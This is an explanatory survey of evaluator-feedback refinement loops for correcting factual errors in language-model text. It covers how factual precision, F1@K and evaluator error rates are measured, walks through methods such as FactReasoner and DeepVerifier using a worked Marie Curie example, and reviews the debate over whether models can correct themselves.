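# Refinement loops that use evaluator feedback to correct text written by language models, and when they improve factual accuracy

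## What an evaluator feedback loop is and how factual accuracy is measured

A refinement loop improves text written by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model writes a draft, an evaluator reports what is wrong with it, and a model revises it. The cycle can run once or several times. Researchers have built such loops for computer code, arithmetic, dialogue and factual prose. In factual prose, the aim is to make more of the names, dates and other statements correct.

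The model that produces the first draft is the writer. The evaluator can be a model, a program or a person, and what it returns is feedback. The reviser changes the draft in response to the feedback, and it is often the same model as the writer. In pseudocode:

```
draft = writer(task)
repeat up to N times:
    feedback = evaluator(draft, evidence)
    if feedback reports no errors: stop
    draft = reviser(draft, feedback)
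return draft
```

The outside evidence in the third line is optional. It is information the writer did not have when drafting, such as retrieved web pages, tool output or an expert's comment. A model that judges its own text without outside evidence is doing self-critique.

Suppose the writer produces this draft:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. She disliked public ceremonies.

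The chemistry prize was awarded in 1911. An evaluator that looks up the date can return the feedback "the chemistry prize was in 1911, not 1910", and the reviser then has one digit to change. The last sentence is harder to check because the evaluator may find nothing about ceremonies.

### Origins and neighbouring methods

Researchers developed this design in 2022 and the first half of 2023. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) followed the routine of human fact-checkers. It took a finished passage from any model, searched the web for evidence on each point and edited whatever disagreed with the evidence. *Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) added written feedback. Its system checked a ChatGPT answer against retrieved evidence, stated what lacked support, and queried ChatGPT again until an answer passed. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023)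 used no outside evidence and had a single model write, criticise and revise. None of its seven test tasks measured the factual accuracy of prose. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) turned a score, often just pass or fail, into a written reflection that the model kept in memory for a new attempt. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, gave the evaluator a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics, after finding that models checked their own answers unreliably.

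Recent loops keep this structure but use more elaborate components. In *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), the feedback lists the false and unverified claims together with the evidence connected to them, and the program discards any revision that doesn't raise the text's score.

Sampling many drafts and choosing one also requires a way to judge drafts, but unlike a feedback loop, it doesn't revise them. Gou and colleagues compared their loop with a version of this procedure in which a model answers the same question 10 or 20 times and a vote picks the answer. If all ten drafts date Curie's chemistry prize to 1910, choosing among them cannot produce the correct year, 1911, but one line of feedback could lead the model to correct the date.

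Training on feedback changes the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), while a refinement loop changes only the text. *FactAlign* (2024), for example, trains models for factuality in long answers, which should improve every later first draft. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) points out that correcting text after it is generated requires neither training nor access to the parameters, so it also works on models that a company offers only as a service.

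In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro write lessons from past feedback into files and consult those files before the next task. After two rounds of feedback, the models' new first drafts scored about as well as drafts that the same models had critiqued and rewritten during the task. The scores came from rubrics for qualities such as writing style and ethical reasoning, so the result is not direct evidence about factual accuracy.

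### Supported and true

An evaluator compares a sentence with a written source because it cannot observe the facts directly. Most measures of factual accuracy therefore count the claims in a text that a given source supports, where a claim is a short statement that can be judged true or false by itself.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give the standard test for whether a source supports a statement. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". The statement must first be understandable on its own. "She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" cannot pass until a name replaces "She", and a statement that someone died over 15 years ago needs the date it was made. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether the statement is true, and they leave the quality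 of the source to separate measures. Gao and colleagues adopt the same test and also warn that attribution does not entail correctness.

A source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI, a search engine built on a language model, that human annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. One claim, about the awards that a film brought its director, repeated a Wikipedia sentence that was wrong and that a table elsewhere in Wikipedia contradicted. Three were annotation errors. In one of those, PerplexityAI had correctly stated that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but the information was on Wikipedia's page about the newspaper and not on its page about him. Another seven were errors by PerplexityAI that annotators could establish only by reading a whole page, often because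 the page didn't mention something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. Such an omission is decent evidence against a claim that a film star played a major role, but poor evidence against a claim about almost any minor detail.

For the Curie draft, take as the source the Nobel Prize website's page *Marie Curie*. The draft contains five claims.

| Claim | What the source gives | Label |
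|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | 7 November 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Shared with Pierre Curie, 1903 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910 | 1911 | False |
| Marie Curie disliked public ceremonies | Nothing | Unverified |

The year 1910 appears on the page as the year she produced radium as a pure metal, so an evaluator that only looked for the year near her name would find it.

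The fifth claim might be true. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues label such claims "unverified". Their program estimates the probability that each claim is true given the evidence, and a claim is unverified when that probability is exactly one half, the starting value for every claim. Min and colleagues count a relevant claim as either supported or not, so an unverified claim lowers a text's score as much as a false one. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer object that metrics of this type assume every claim can plausibly be proven true or false, which does not hold for most kinds of writing.

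### Scoring a text

Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that the evidence supports. If a text has $n$ claims and the source supports $S$ of them,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{n}$$

For the Curie draft this is 3/5, or 0.6. Counting whole sentences would give 1/3, since only the first sentence is entirely correct. Min and colleagues chose claims as the unit because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They tested models from early 2023, and ChatGPT scored 58% and PerplexityAI 71%. Those scores are now useful mainly for the pattern they show. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people it described became more obscure, and every model was less accurate in the later parts of a biography than in the earlier ones.

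Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the definition: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia satisfy these fairly well, but the definition still gives the year of Curie's second Nobel Prize the same weight as her taste in ceremonies.

A model can also get high precision by writing very little. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that longer answers have lower precision, chiefly because the model uses up the facts it knows reliably. Cut the Curie draft down to "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and its precision rises to 1. To offset this, researchers set a target of $K$ supported claims and measure how far the text gets towards it:

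$$\text{recall up to } K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either part is low:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall up to } K}{\text{precision} + \text{recall up to } K}$$

and it is 0 when the source supports nothing. With $K = 5$ the Curie draft has recall 3/5 and so F1@5 is 0.6 as well. The one-claim version has recall 0.2 and F1@5 of 0.33.

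The choice of $K$ strongly affects the score. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the texts they test, while *FactAlign* reports F1@100. The unchanged Curie draft would score 0.75 with $K = 3$ and about 0.06 with $K = 100$, so F1@K figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same $K$. Recall up to $K$ also doesn't measure whether a text includes the important facts, because any $K$ supported claims give full recall, however trivial they are.

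Texts with citations allow a stricter check, against the particular page that each claim cites. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, use two measures for research reports:

$$\text{citation faithfulness} = \frac{\text{cited claims that their sources support}}{\text{all cited claims}}$$

$$\text{claim groundedness} = \frac{\text{cited claims that their sources support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

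If the Curie draft cited the Nobel page for everything except the sentence about ceremonies, its citation faithfulness would be 3/4 and its groundedness 3/5. In real reports the gap can be much wider. On one set of research questions, first drafts from OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, scored 63.6% on faithfulness and 28.8% on groundedness. More than half of the claims seem to have carried no citation, so they are unchecked, and an unknown share of them will be true.

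### Scoring the evaluator and the reviser

The scores above measure the text, so when a loop fails to improve one, they don't show whether the evaluator missed the errors or the reviser mishandled the feedback. Four more rates distinguish these two causes. The right-hand column uses a hypothetical example in which the evaluator flags both 1910 and 1867 as wrong years, and the reviser corrects 1910 to 1911 but loses the word "Warsaw" while rewriting the first sentence.

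| Rate | Formula | Curie draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator recall | Errors flagged ÷ all errors | 1/1 |
| False-alarm rate | Correct claims flagged ÷ all correct claims | 1/3 |
| Fix rate | Wrong or missing items put right ÷ all wrong or missing items | 1/1 |
| Break rate | Correct items spoiled or lost ÷ all items correct before | 1/3 |

The claim about ceremonies stays out of all four until a source confirms or refutes it. Evaluator recall concerns the errors that an evaluator catches. It is unrelated to recall up to $K$, which concerns the supported claims that a text contains.

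Measuring evaluator recall requires texts with known errors. Researchers can plant the errors, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did when they had a model write deliberately false answers for half of a 17,522-item dataset. Published figures can also sometimes give an upper limit on recall. Madaan and colleagues report that when ChatGPT was asked for feedback on its own solutions to mathematics problems, it answered that everything looked good in 94% of cases. It had solved only about 75% of the problems, so about 25% of its solutions were wrong, and it objected to at most 6%. Its recall was therefore below a quarter, even if every objection was justified.

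Some published fix and break rates count something other than claims. Chen and colleagues count items on a checklist of what a good report should cover. Their version of the fix rate, called the incorporation rate, is the share of items requested in the feedback that are fully covered after revision. Their break rate includes any item whose coverage drops, even from full to partial. A high break rate therefore means that a revision lost content, but the remaining sentences may all be accurate.

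Fix rate and break rate have different denominators, and comparing them directly misleads. Let $p$ be the share of items that are correct before revision. If the revision adds no new items, it leaves more of them correct than before only when

$$\text{fix rate} \times (1 - p) > \text{break rate} \times p$$

A reviser that corrects half of the wrong claims in a draft and introduces errors into a tenth of the correct ones can improve a weak draft but make a strong one less accurate. If 60 of a draft's 100 claims are correct, the reviser fixes 20 and breaks 6, which raises the number correct to 74. If 90 are correct, it fixes 5 and breaks 9, which lowers the number to 86.

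## How the evaluator finds factual errors in a draft

The reviser works from the evaluator's list of errors, so it will probably leave in any error the evaluator misses, and it may change a correct sentence the evaluator flags by mistake. Most evaluators of factual prose build the list in four steps: they split the draft into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, retrieve evidence, and judge each claim against that evidence.

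### Splitting the draft

A language model usually splits the draft into claims. It should split the middle sentence of the Curie draft into two claims, one for each prize. But it might add a third, "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", which is true and repeats part of the claim about 1910. The draft would then have six claims, and its precision would rise from 3/5 to 4/6 with no change to the text.

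Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found such splits in the output of VeriScore, the checker by Song, Kim and Iyyer. In one biography, VeriScore twice counted the claim that a woman was a community leader. In another, it extracted bare song titles as claims and marked them supported. Two annotators reviewed 300 of its claims, and both judged that 24 were not claims. The splitting also varies between runs. When VeriScore was run twice on the same texts, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A small rise in precision after a revision may therefore come from the splitting.

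*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by checking whole sentences and failing a sentence if any part of it fails. This suits a benchmark but gives a reviser less information. In the Curie example, the label on the middle sentence wouldn't show which of the two prizes has the wrong year.

### Making each claim understandable alone

Replacing pronouns with names, such as "She" with "Marie Curie", is the easy part of making a claim verifiable. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a small model also restore missing times, causes and comparisons, add whatever the claim presupposes, and check that the result was concrete enough to verify. The claims came from answers that eleven language models gave to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Human annotators still found that 175 of the 1,913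 resulting claims, about 9%, could not be true or false, often because they were opinions.

Many claims also need a date: the answers to 46% of the questions in that benchmark can change over time.

Some models check a claim much less accurately when they are given the whole draft, although this would be simpler than giving them the claim alone. Niwa and colleagues tested six models as checkers, and the four open models, which had 8 to 12 billion parameters, all became much worse. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw only the claim, its date and the deciding passage. With the question and full answer added, it labelled 93% as supported, although the prompt told it to judge only the claim. It seems to have treated the rest of the answer as evidence for the claim. The added text affected GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 far less.

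### Finding evidence

The evaluator next searches for passages that bear on each claim. If it uses the claim itself as the query, any error in it becomes part of the search. For example, a search for "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910" may return pages about her work on radium in that year. The evaluator can leave out the wrong year by searching for "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" instead.

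Finding relevant pages is often not enough to settle a claim. Niwa and colleagues collected about nine candidate pages per claim and found none for only two claims, but annotators still could not settle 29% of the claims from those pages. The sentence about ceremonies in the Curie draft could easily remain unsettled too, even if a search returned ten good biographies.

The errors an evaluator finds can depend heavily on the source it checks against. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies, written by Llama 3.1 8B, first against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. The web results supported 35% of the claims, while the Wikipedia articles supported 14%. A loop that used only the Wikipedia article would therefore flag many more claims in the same text for revision.

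Widening the search lets in weaker sources, so some evaluators filter or rank what they retrieve. Niwa and colleagues accept only pages from 1,397 approved domains, including government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. They also exclude two fact-checking sites, because a page there might state the verdict. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, combine a search engine, Wikipedia and a database of facts, then rank the results. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, gives paywalls and broken links their own label, so that an access failure doesn't count against a claim.

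The evaluator must then find the relevant lines. Niwa and colleagues measured how well six checkers did this using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The table shows the range of scores when each checker was given only the claim, without its surrounding answer.

| What the checker received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
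| No evidence | 0.44–0.60 |
| The deciding passage | 0.69–0.77 |
| Extracts from up to ten candidate pages | 0.46–0.71 |

The third row has the widest range because some of the open models had trouble picking the right page. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 scored almost the same with the candidate extracts as with the body text of the correct page.

### Reaching a verdict

If a draft says that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910 and the Nobel website gives the year as 1911, the evaluator has to infer the contradiction. Automated evaluators and people often disagree about this step. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared an automated judge's verdicts on 99 claims from an encyclopedia written by GPT-5-mini with those of a human expert who reviewed the same evidence. The judge marked 33 claims as supported, 33 as refuted and 33 as having insufficient evidence, while the expert counted 37, 24 and 38. Agreement was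 lowest on the refuted claims, where the dispute was usually about whether the evidence contradicted the claim or just didn't mention it. The distinction affects the revision, because a reviser would replace a date that the evidence contradicts but might delete one that it doesn't mention.

Some checkers are small classifiers trained to recognise when a passage entails a claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. Others are general language models given a prompt. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) gave both kinds the same five sentences for each scientific claim, and they agreed on only 31% to 38% of claims. When they disagreed, the language model was right in 76% to 78% of cases and the classifier in 12% to 14%.

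The language models also made different kinds of errors. Qwen3 failed to accept 289 of 858 supported claims but accepted only 2 refuted ones, while Mistral accepted 57 refuted ones. Requiring the two kinds of checker to agree made the results worse. For Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overrode 133 correct ones.

Two checkers can also give very different results for the same system. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, flagged 28.8% as unsupported, and a language model flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%. Without human labels, these figures don't show which checker was more accurate.

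A language model used as an evaluator may also make errors by judging a claim against its training data instead of the source document. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, gave GPT-4o-mini documents altered to contradict well-known facts, so it should have scored summaries that matched the altered document higher. In 3.1% of cases, it gave a higher score to a summary that was true in the real world but unsupported by the document. It made the equivalent mistake with unaltered documents in 0.2% of cases. The effect is small, but it matters most when a source reports something newer than the evaluator's training data.

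### Weighing sources that conflict: FactReasoner

When passages conflict, a prompted checker resolves the conflict in a way the user can't inspect. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) instead uses probabilities to calculate the answer. FactReasoner is also the evaluator in FACTCORRECTOR, the loop by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues.

FactReasoner represents each claim and each retrieved passage as a variable that is either true or false. A claim starts with a probability of 0.5 of being true. A passage from a reliable source starts at 0.99, and the user can choose a lower value for a source that deserves less trust. A language model then decides whether each passage entails a claim, contradicts it or is neutral. The probability $p$ that the model gives to its decision sets the strength of the link, and neutral pairs get no link. Each link assigns these weights:

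| Passage | Claim | Weight if the passage entails the claim | Weight if it contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| True | False | $1-p$ | $p$ |
| False | True | $p$ | $p$ |
| False | False | $p$ | $p$ |

The last two rows are equal within each column, so a false passage is not evidence for or against the claim. The program scores each combination of true and false values by multiplying all its starting probabilities and link weights. It then adds the scores of the combinations in which the claim is true and divides by the total for all combinations. The result is the claim's posterior, its probability after the evidence.

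Take the claim that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910. Suppose a web page gives that date and entails the claim with $p = 0.8$, while the Nobel website gives 1911 and contradicts it with $p = 0.9$. These are the probabilities in Marinescu and colleagues' own example. If the claim is true, the two passages contribute

$$0.99 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.108$$

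If it is false, they contribute

$$0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.206 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.9$$

With the claim's own starting value of 0.5 on each side, the posterior is

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.108}{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.108 + 0.5 \times 0.206 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.0432}{0.1359} \approx 0.32$$

The claim is more likely false than true, so it goes into the feedback. The same weights show what happens when the evidence changes:

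| Evidence | Posterior | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No related passage | 0.50 | Unverified |
| The web page only | 0.80 | True |
| The web page and the Nobel website | 0.32 | False |
| The same two, with the web page's starting probability cut to 0.5 | 0.16 | False |
| Two web pages giving 1910, and the Nobel website | 0.64 | True |

The last row shows a weakness in the calculation, which counts the two web pages as independent evidence although one may have copied the other. Linking them as equivalent doesn't help, because both still count towards the claim. Lower starting probabilities for doubtful sites would help, but someone has to set them.

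A further passage can also undermine a source. In Marinescu and colleagues' example, a third passage contradicts the one that disputes the claim, which raises the claim's posterior probability from 0.32 to 0.59. A rise this large requires a nearly certain contradiction. If the third passage also has a prior of 0.99 but contradicts the other with $p = 0.9$, the posterior reaches only 0.41.

The number of comparisons grows quickly. Suppose a draft has $n$ claims, and the search finds $k$ passages for each claim and $m$ distinct passages in all. The simplest version of FactReasoner compares each claim only with its own passages, which takes about $kn$ model calls. A fuller version compares every claim with every passage, which takes $nm$ calls. The fullest version also compares the passages with one another, which adds about $m^2$ calls. With three passages per claim and no duplicates, the five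 Curie claims take 15, 75 or 285 calls in the three versions, and a biography with 31 claims takes 93, 2,883 or more than 11,000. A prompted checker takes about one call per claim.

Marinescu and colleagues tested the three versions on 157 human-labeled ChatGPT biographies, using Wikipedia passages and Llama 3.1 70B. Comparing every claim with every passage raised F1, the balance of precision and recall in finding supported claims, from 0.71 to 0.83. Prompted checkers scored between 0.64 and 0.73. The gain makes sense because a passage retrieved to check Curie's birthplace may well mention her prizes, which helps check other claims. Comparing the passages with one another added nothing on these biographies, where most of the passages agreed.

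FactReasoner's advantage over the prompted checkers almost disappeared with Google results. FactReasoner again scored 0.83, but the prompted checkers rose to 0.81 or 0.82. It also estimated the biographies' average precision at 0.77, while the human labels gave 0.62. Marinescu and colleagues attribute this to noisier web pages. Some of the difference may come from true claims that Wikipedia omits, because the human annotators judged the claims against Wikipedia.

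### Asking a few narrow questions: DeepVerifier

FactReasoner checks everything, which is impractical when a research agent has read dozens of pages to produce one answer. The agent runs collected for *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) averaged 8.2 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, which is more than any model can read at once. The paper's evaluator, DeepVerifier, instead looks for the places where the agent is most likely to have made a mistake.

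The evaluator first summarises the agent's run, listing the sources the agent visited at each step and what it took from them. It compares this summary with a list of 13 kinds of failure, which annotators compiled from 555 mistakes by an earlier agent, and notes suspicious steps. Based on these steps, it writes up to three questions that a source can answer. A separate agent looks up the answers on the web, and a judge then scores the original answer from 1 to 4, rejecting it if the score is 1 or 2.

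For the Curie draft, the summary might show that the date 1910 came from a quiz site. The question would then be "What year does the Nobel Prize website give for Curie's chemistry prize?" That is much easier to answer reliably than "Is this biography correct?"

Wan and colleagues tested the design on GAIA-Web, a set of web-browsing tasks with short answers. The agent and the evaluator both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which correspond to 90 answers, 42 of them wrong.

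| Version | Wrong answers rejected (recall) | Correct answers rejected | Precision of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 (71%) | 10 of 48 | 75% |
| Without decomposition | 20 of 42 (48%) | 3 of 48 | 87% |
| Without looking anything up | 6 of 42 (14%) | 0 of 48 | 100% |

The version of the evaluator that looked nothing up rejected only wrong answers, but it also accepted 36 wrong answers. It caught obvious failures, such as a crashed tool, but accepted errors that sounded plausible. This problem recurs when the writer and the evaluator make the same errors.

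Without decomposition, the evaluator could search the web but had to judge the whole task at once. Wan and colleagues observed that it tended to redo the task from the beginning, which left it open to the same reasoning errors as the original agent. The most common mistakes they list were in finding sources, such as relying on generic searches or consulting the wrong evidence, which suggests how errors get repeated. On a second attempt, the same model can run the same search, reach the same incomplete page and treat the matching answer as confirmation. Asking about a named source avoids this repetition because the evaluator has to check that source.

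With decomposition, the evaluator caught ten more wrong answers but rejected seven more correct ones, so it judged only three more of the 90 answers correctly. High recall matters when a loop stops once the evaluator accepts an answer, because any error the evaluator missed remains. But over repeated rounds, false alarms also lead the model to replace some correct answers with wrong ones.

### How often checkers agree with people

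When given the evidence, recent models agree with people most of the time about whether it supports a claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one annotator found 46 unsupported claims in a sample. Gemini-3 Flash missed none, GPT-5.2 missed one and Grok 4.1 Fast missed seven. Another, more lenient annotator thought that 12 of the claims GPT-5.2 flagged were supported. The sample had equal numbers of claims that Gemini accepted and rejected, so these miss rates may not hold for ordinary text, where supported claims are usually more common. In *Peerify* (2026), automated labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims from peer reviews.

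An evaluator that catches nearly all errors can also flag many correct claims. *AtomCite* (2026) checks whether a cited page in a long document supports a claim. Its main version uses images of the pages and caught 97.3% to 98.6% of the errors that human annotators confirmed. A version that used only the extracted text caught over 99%, but it also flagged nearly half of the supported claims.

Amatya and colleagues found a similar imbalance in VeriScore. They sampled equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims. Where their two annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. The annotators agreed on only 78% of claims, so part of the disagreement between checkers and people comes from hard cases.

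Niwa and colleagues report lower figures. Their six checkers, given the source page, chose the correct label out of three for 65% to 75% of claims. All six did worse on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary details. Sonnet 5, for example, scored 67% on the direct answers and 77% on the details. An average over all claims can therefore overstate a checker's accuracy on the direct answers, which readers care about most.

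Research reports are even harder to check, because the evidence for a sentence is often spread across a paper. Huang and colleagues tested checkers on 621 sentences from such reports, including 120 with planted errors. SAFE and VeriScore match claims against search snippets. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues developed, retrieves whole documents and asks follow-up questions about details in them. All used GPT-4.1 except in the last row of the table. Huang and colleagues count inconclusive sentences as errors. The shares of errors caught are approximate and derived from their published accuracy, precision and recall.

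| Checker | Accuracy | Errors caught | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 56% | about 80% | 59% |
| VeriScore | 53% | about 80% | 63% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69% | about 25% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83% | about 80% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87% | about 80% | 8% |

The snippet-based checkers caught as many errors as DeepFact-Eval, but largely because they rejected most of the sentences they checked. They tended to label a sentence "unsupported" when a search found no matching snippet. GPT-Researcher was too lenient and accepted sources that were only roughly on topic. DeepFact-Eval costs about $1.16 per sentence with GPT-4.1. Checking ten related sentences together cuts this to $0.21 per sentence but lowers accuracy to 76%.

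DeepFact-Eval also had some advantage in this test because it had helped shape the labels. Huang and colleagues built them in rounds. Experts reviewed an AI checker's evidence whenever the checker disagreed with the current label, and DeepFact-Eval was the checker in two of the three review rounds. There was good reason to involve a checker, since specialists with PhD-level training, working alone and in their own fields, correctly judged only 60.8% of 143 hidden test sentences. Rejecting every sentence would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were planted errors. After the three review rounds, the experts reached 90.9%. A disagreement between a checker and a single human label is therefore weak evidence that the checker is wrong, at least for material this difficult.

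The false-alarm rate matters more as drafts get better. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, 90 of them correct, and the rates in the table apply. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 would send the reviser about 8 real errors and 7 false alarms, while VeriScore would send about 8 real errors and 57 false alarms.

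## What the feedback says and whether it brings new information

An evaluator that has found the wrong year in the Curie draft still has to tell the reviser. The table gives five messages the reviser might receive about the same three sentences.

| Kind of feedback | Message about the Curie draft |
|---|---|
| A bare score | "Factual precision: 3/5." |
| Reflect and revise | "Please reflect on your text and revise it." |
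| A located error | "The year of the chemistry prize is wrong." |
| A located error with evidence | "The year of the chemistry prize is wrong. The Nobel Prize website gives 1911." |
| Advice on what to research next | "Take the prize dates from the body that awards the prizes, and look for letters or memoirs about her attitude to ceremonies." |

The instruction "Reflect and revise" is the same for every draft, so it contains no information about this one. A score of 3/5 contains a little, because it narrows the 32 possible patterns of passes and failures across the five claims to ten. A reviser that knows only the score cannot tell which two claims failed, so it could easily rewrite a correct one, such as Curie's birthplace.

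Feedback that locates the error removes most of that doubt. It may even be enough for the reviser to produce the right year, if the model saw both 1910 and 1911 in training and produced the wrong one. If the model learned only 1910, the reviser also needs the evidence, or it has to cut the year. The research advice changes where the reviser searches next without giving the error or the answer, so it is useless to a reviser that can't search.

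The last three messages can therefore give the reviser information it didn't have, but only if the evaluator had it. A model criticising its own draft from memory can also write "the year of the chemistry prize is wrong", but that criticism comes from the same parameters as the draft. Such self-criticism sometimes helps, because a model's parameters can encode the right year even when its draft gives the wrong one. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how often it helps.

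### The dispute over self-critique

Self-critique looked effective in the early loops. Madaan and colleagues reported that models improved their own output on seven tasks, and Shinn and colleagues reported large gains on factual questions after a model reflected on its failed attempts. Both approaches plausibly assumed that spotting an error is easier than avoiding it.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, attributed much of this success to the design of the experiments. Some earlier loops, including Shinn and colleagues' loop for factual questions, had used the true answers to decide when to stop. This prevented the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, and any request to try again revealed that its answer was wrong.

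Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the true answers, for up to two rounds. GSM8K contains school math problems, and CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. HotpotQA, the closest of the three to factual prose, contains questions that require combining several facts, and the models answered them from memory. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

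| Model and test | First answer | True answers decide when to stop | Model decides for itself, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every row with a gain in the third column has a loss in the fourth. The HotpotQA figures come from only 100 questions, so a six-point fall there is a difference of six questions.

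CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. If GPT-3.5 used the true answers only to learn which of its choices were wrong, then guessed at random among the remaining options up to twice per question, its accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 87.9%. The actual loop reached 89.7%, so random guessing with this information could account for nearly all of the gain.

Madaan and colleagues' experiments had a different flaw. In one of their tasks, the model had to write text containing a list of given words, and the feedback prompt explained the task better than the prompt for the first draft. With those prompts, Huang and colleagues saw the score rise from 53.0 to 61.1 after seven model calls. They then wrote a clearer first prompt, which scored 81.8 in a single call. Adding self-critique lowered the score to 75.1.

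Three copies of ChatGPT that criticised one another's solutions reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K, using nine responses per problem. A majority vote over the same number of independent responses was more accurate, at 88.2%.

They argue that a model with a good prompt already gives close to its best answer the first time, and that asking it to look for problems pushes it towards changing something. GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA fits this explanation, because the wrong options there usually look somewhat relevant. GPT-4 kept its first answer more often and lost less accuracy.

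Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found the same flaws in many other papers. They concluded that no major study had shown prompted self-critique working on general tasks under fair conditions. Models could revise well when they had reliable feedback, so the main obstacle was producing that feedback.

The survey allows an exception for answers that can be split into parts much easier to check than to produce. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can then check each person's birthplace separately. A biography can be split in a similar way, but asking separately when Curie won her chemistry prize helps only if the model answers 1911.

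Kamoi and colleagues agree that outside evidence improves revisions, but they object to how researchers often measure the improvement. For example, Gao and colleagues' RARR searches the web after the draft exists, while the model that writes the draft has no access to search. Such a test can show that the final text is good, but not that revising works better than giving the model the same pages at the start. The objection also applies to several of the newer experiments.

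### Self-critique in newer models

The models in that dispute are far less capable than today's. Current models do improve their answers through self-critique on some tasks, mostly those where they can check an answer without looking anything up.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer, reconsider and revise once. One test was a logic puzzle in which the model picks true or false for each variable to make a long formula true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check by putting the values in. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these puzzles rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and none of its correct answers became wrong.

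The same paper includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. On these questions, the accuracy of the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 34.2% to 35.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model corrected 16% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

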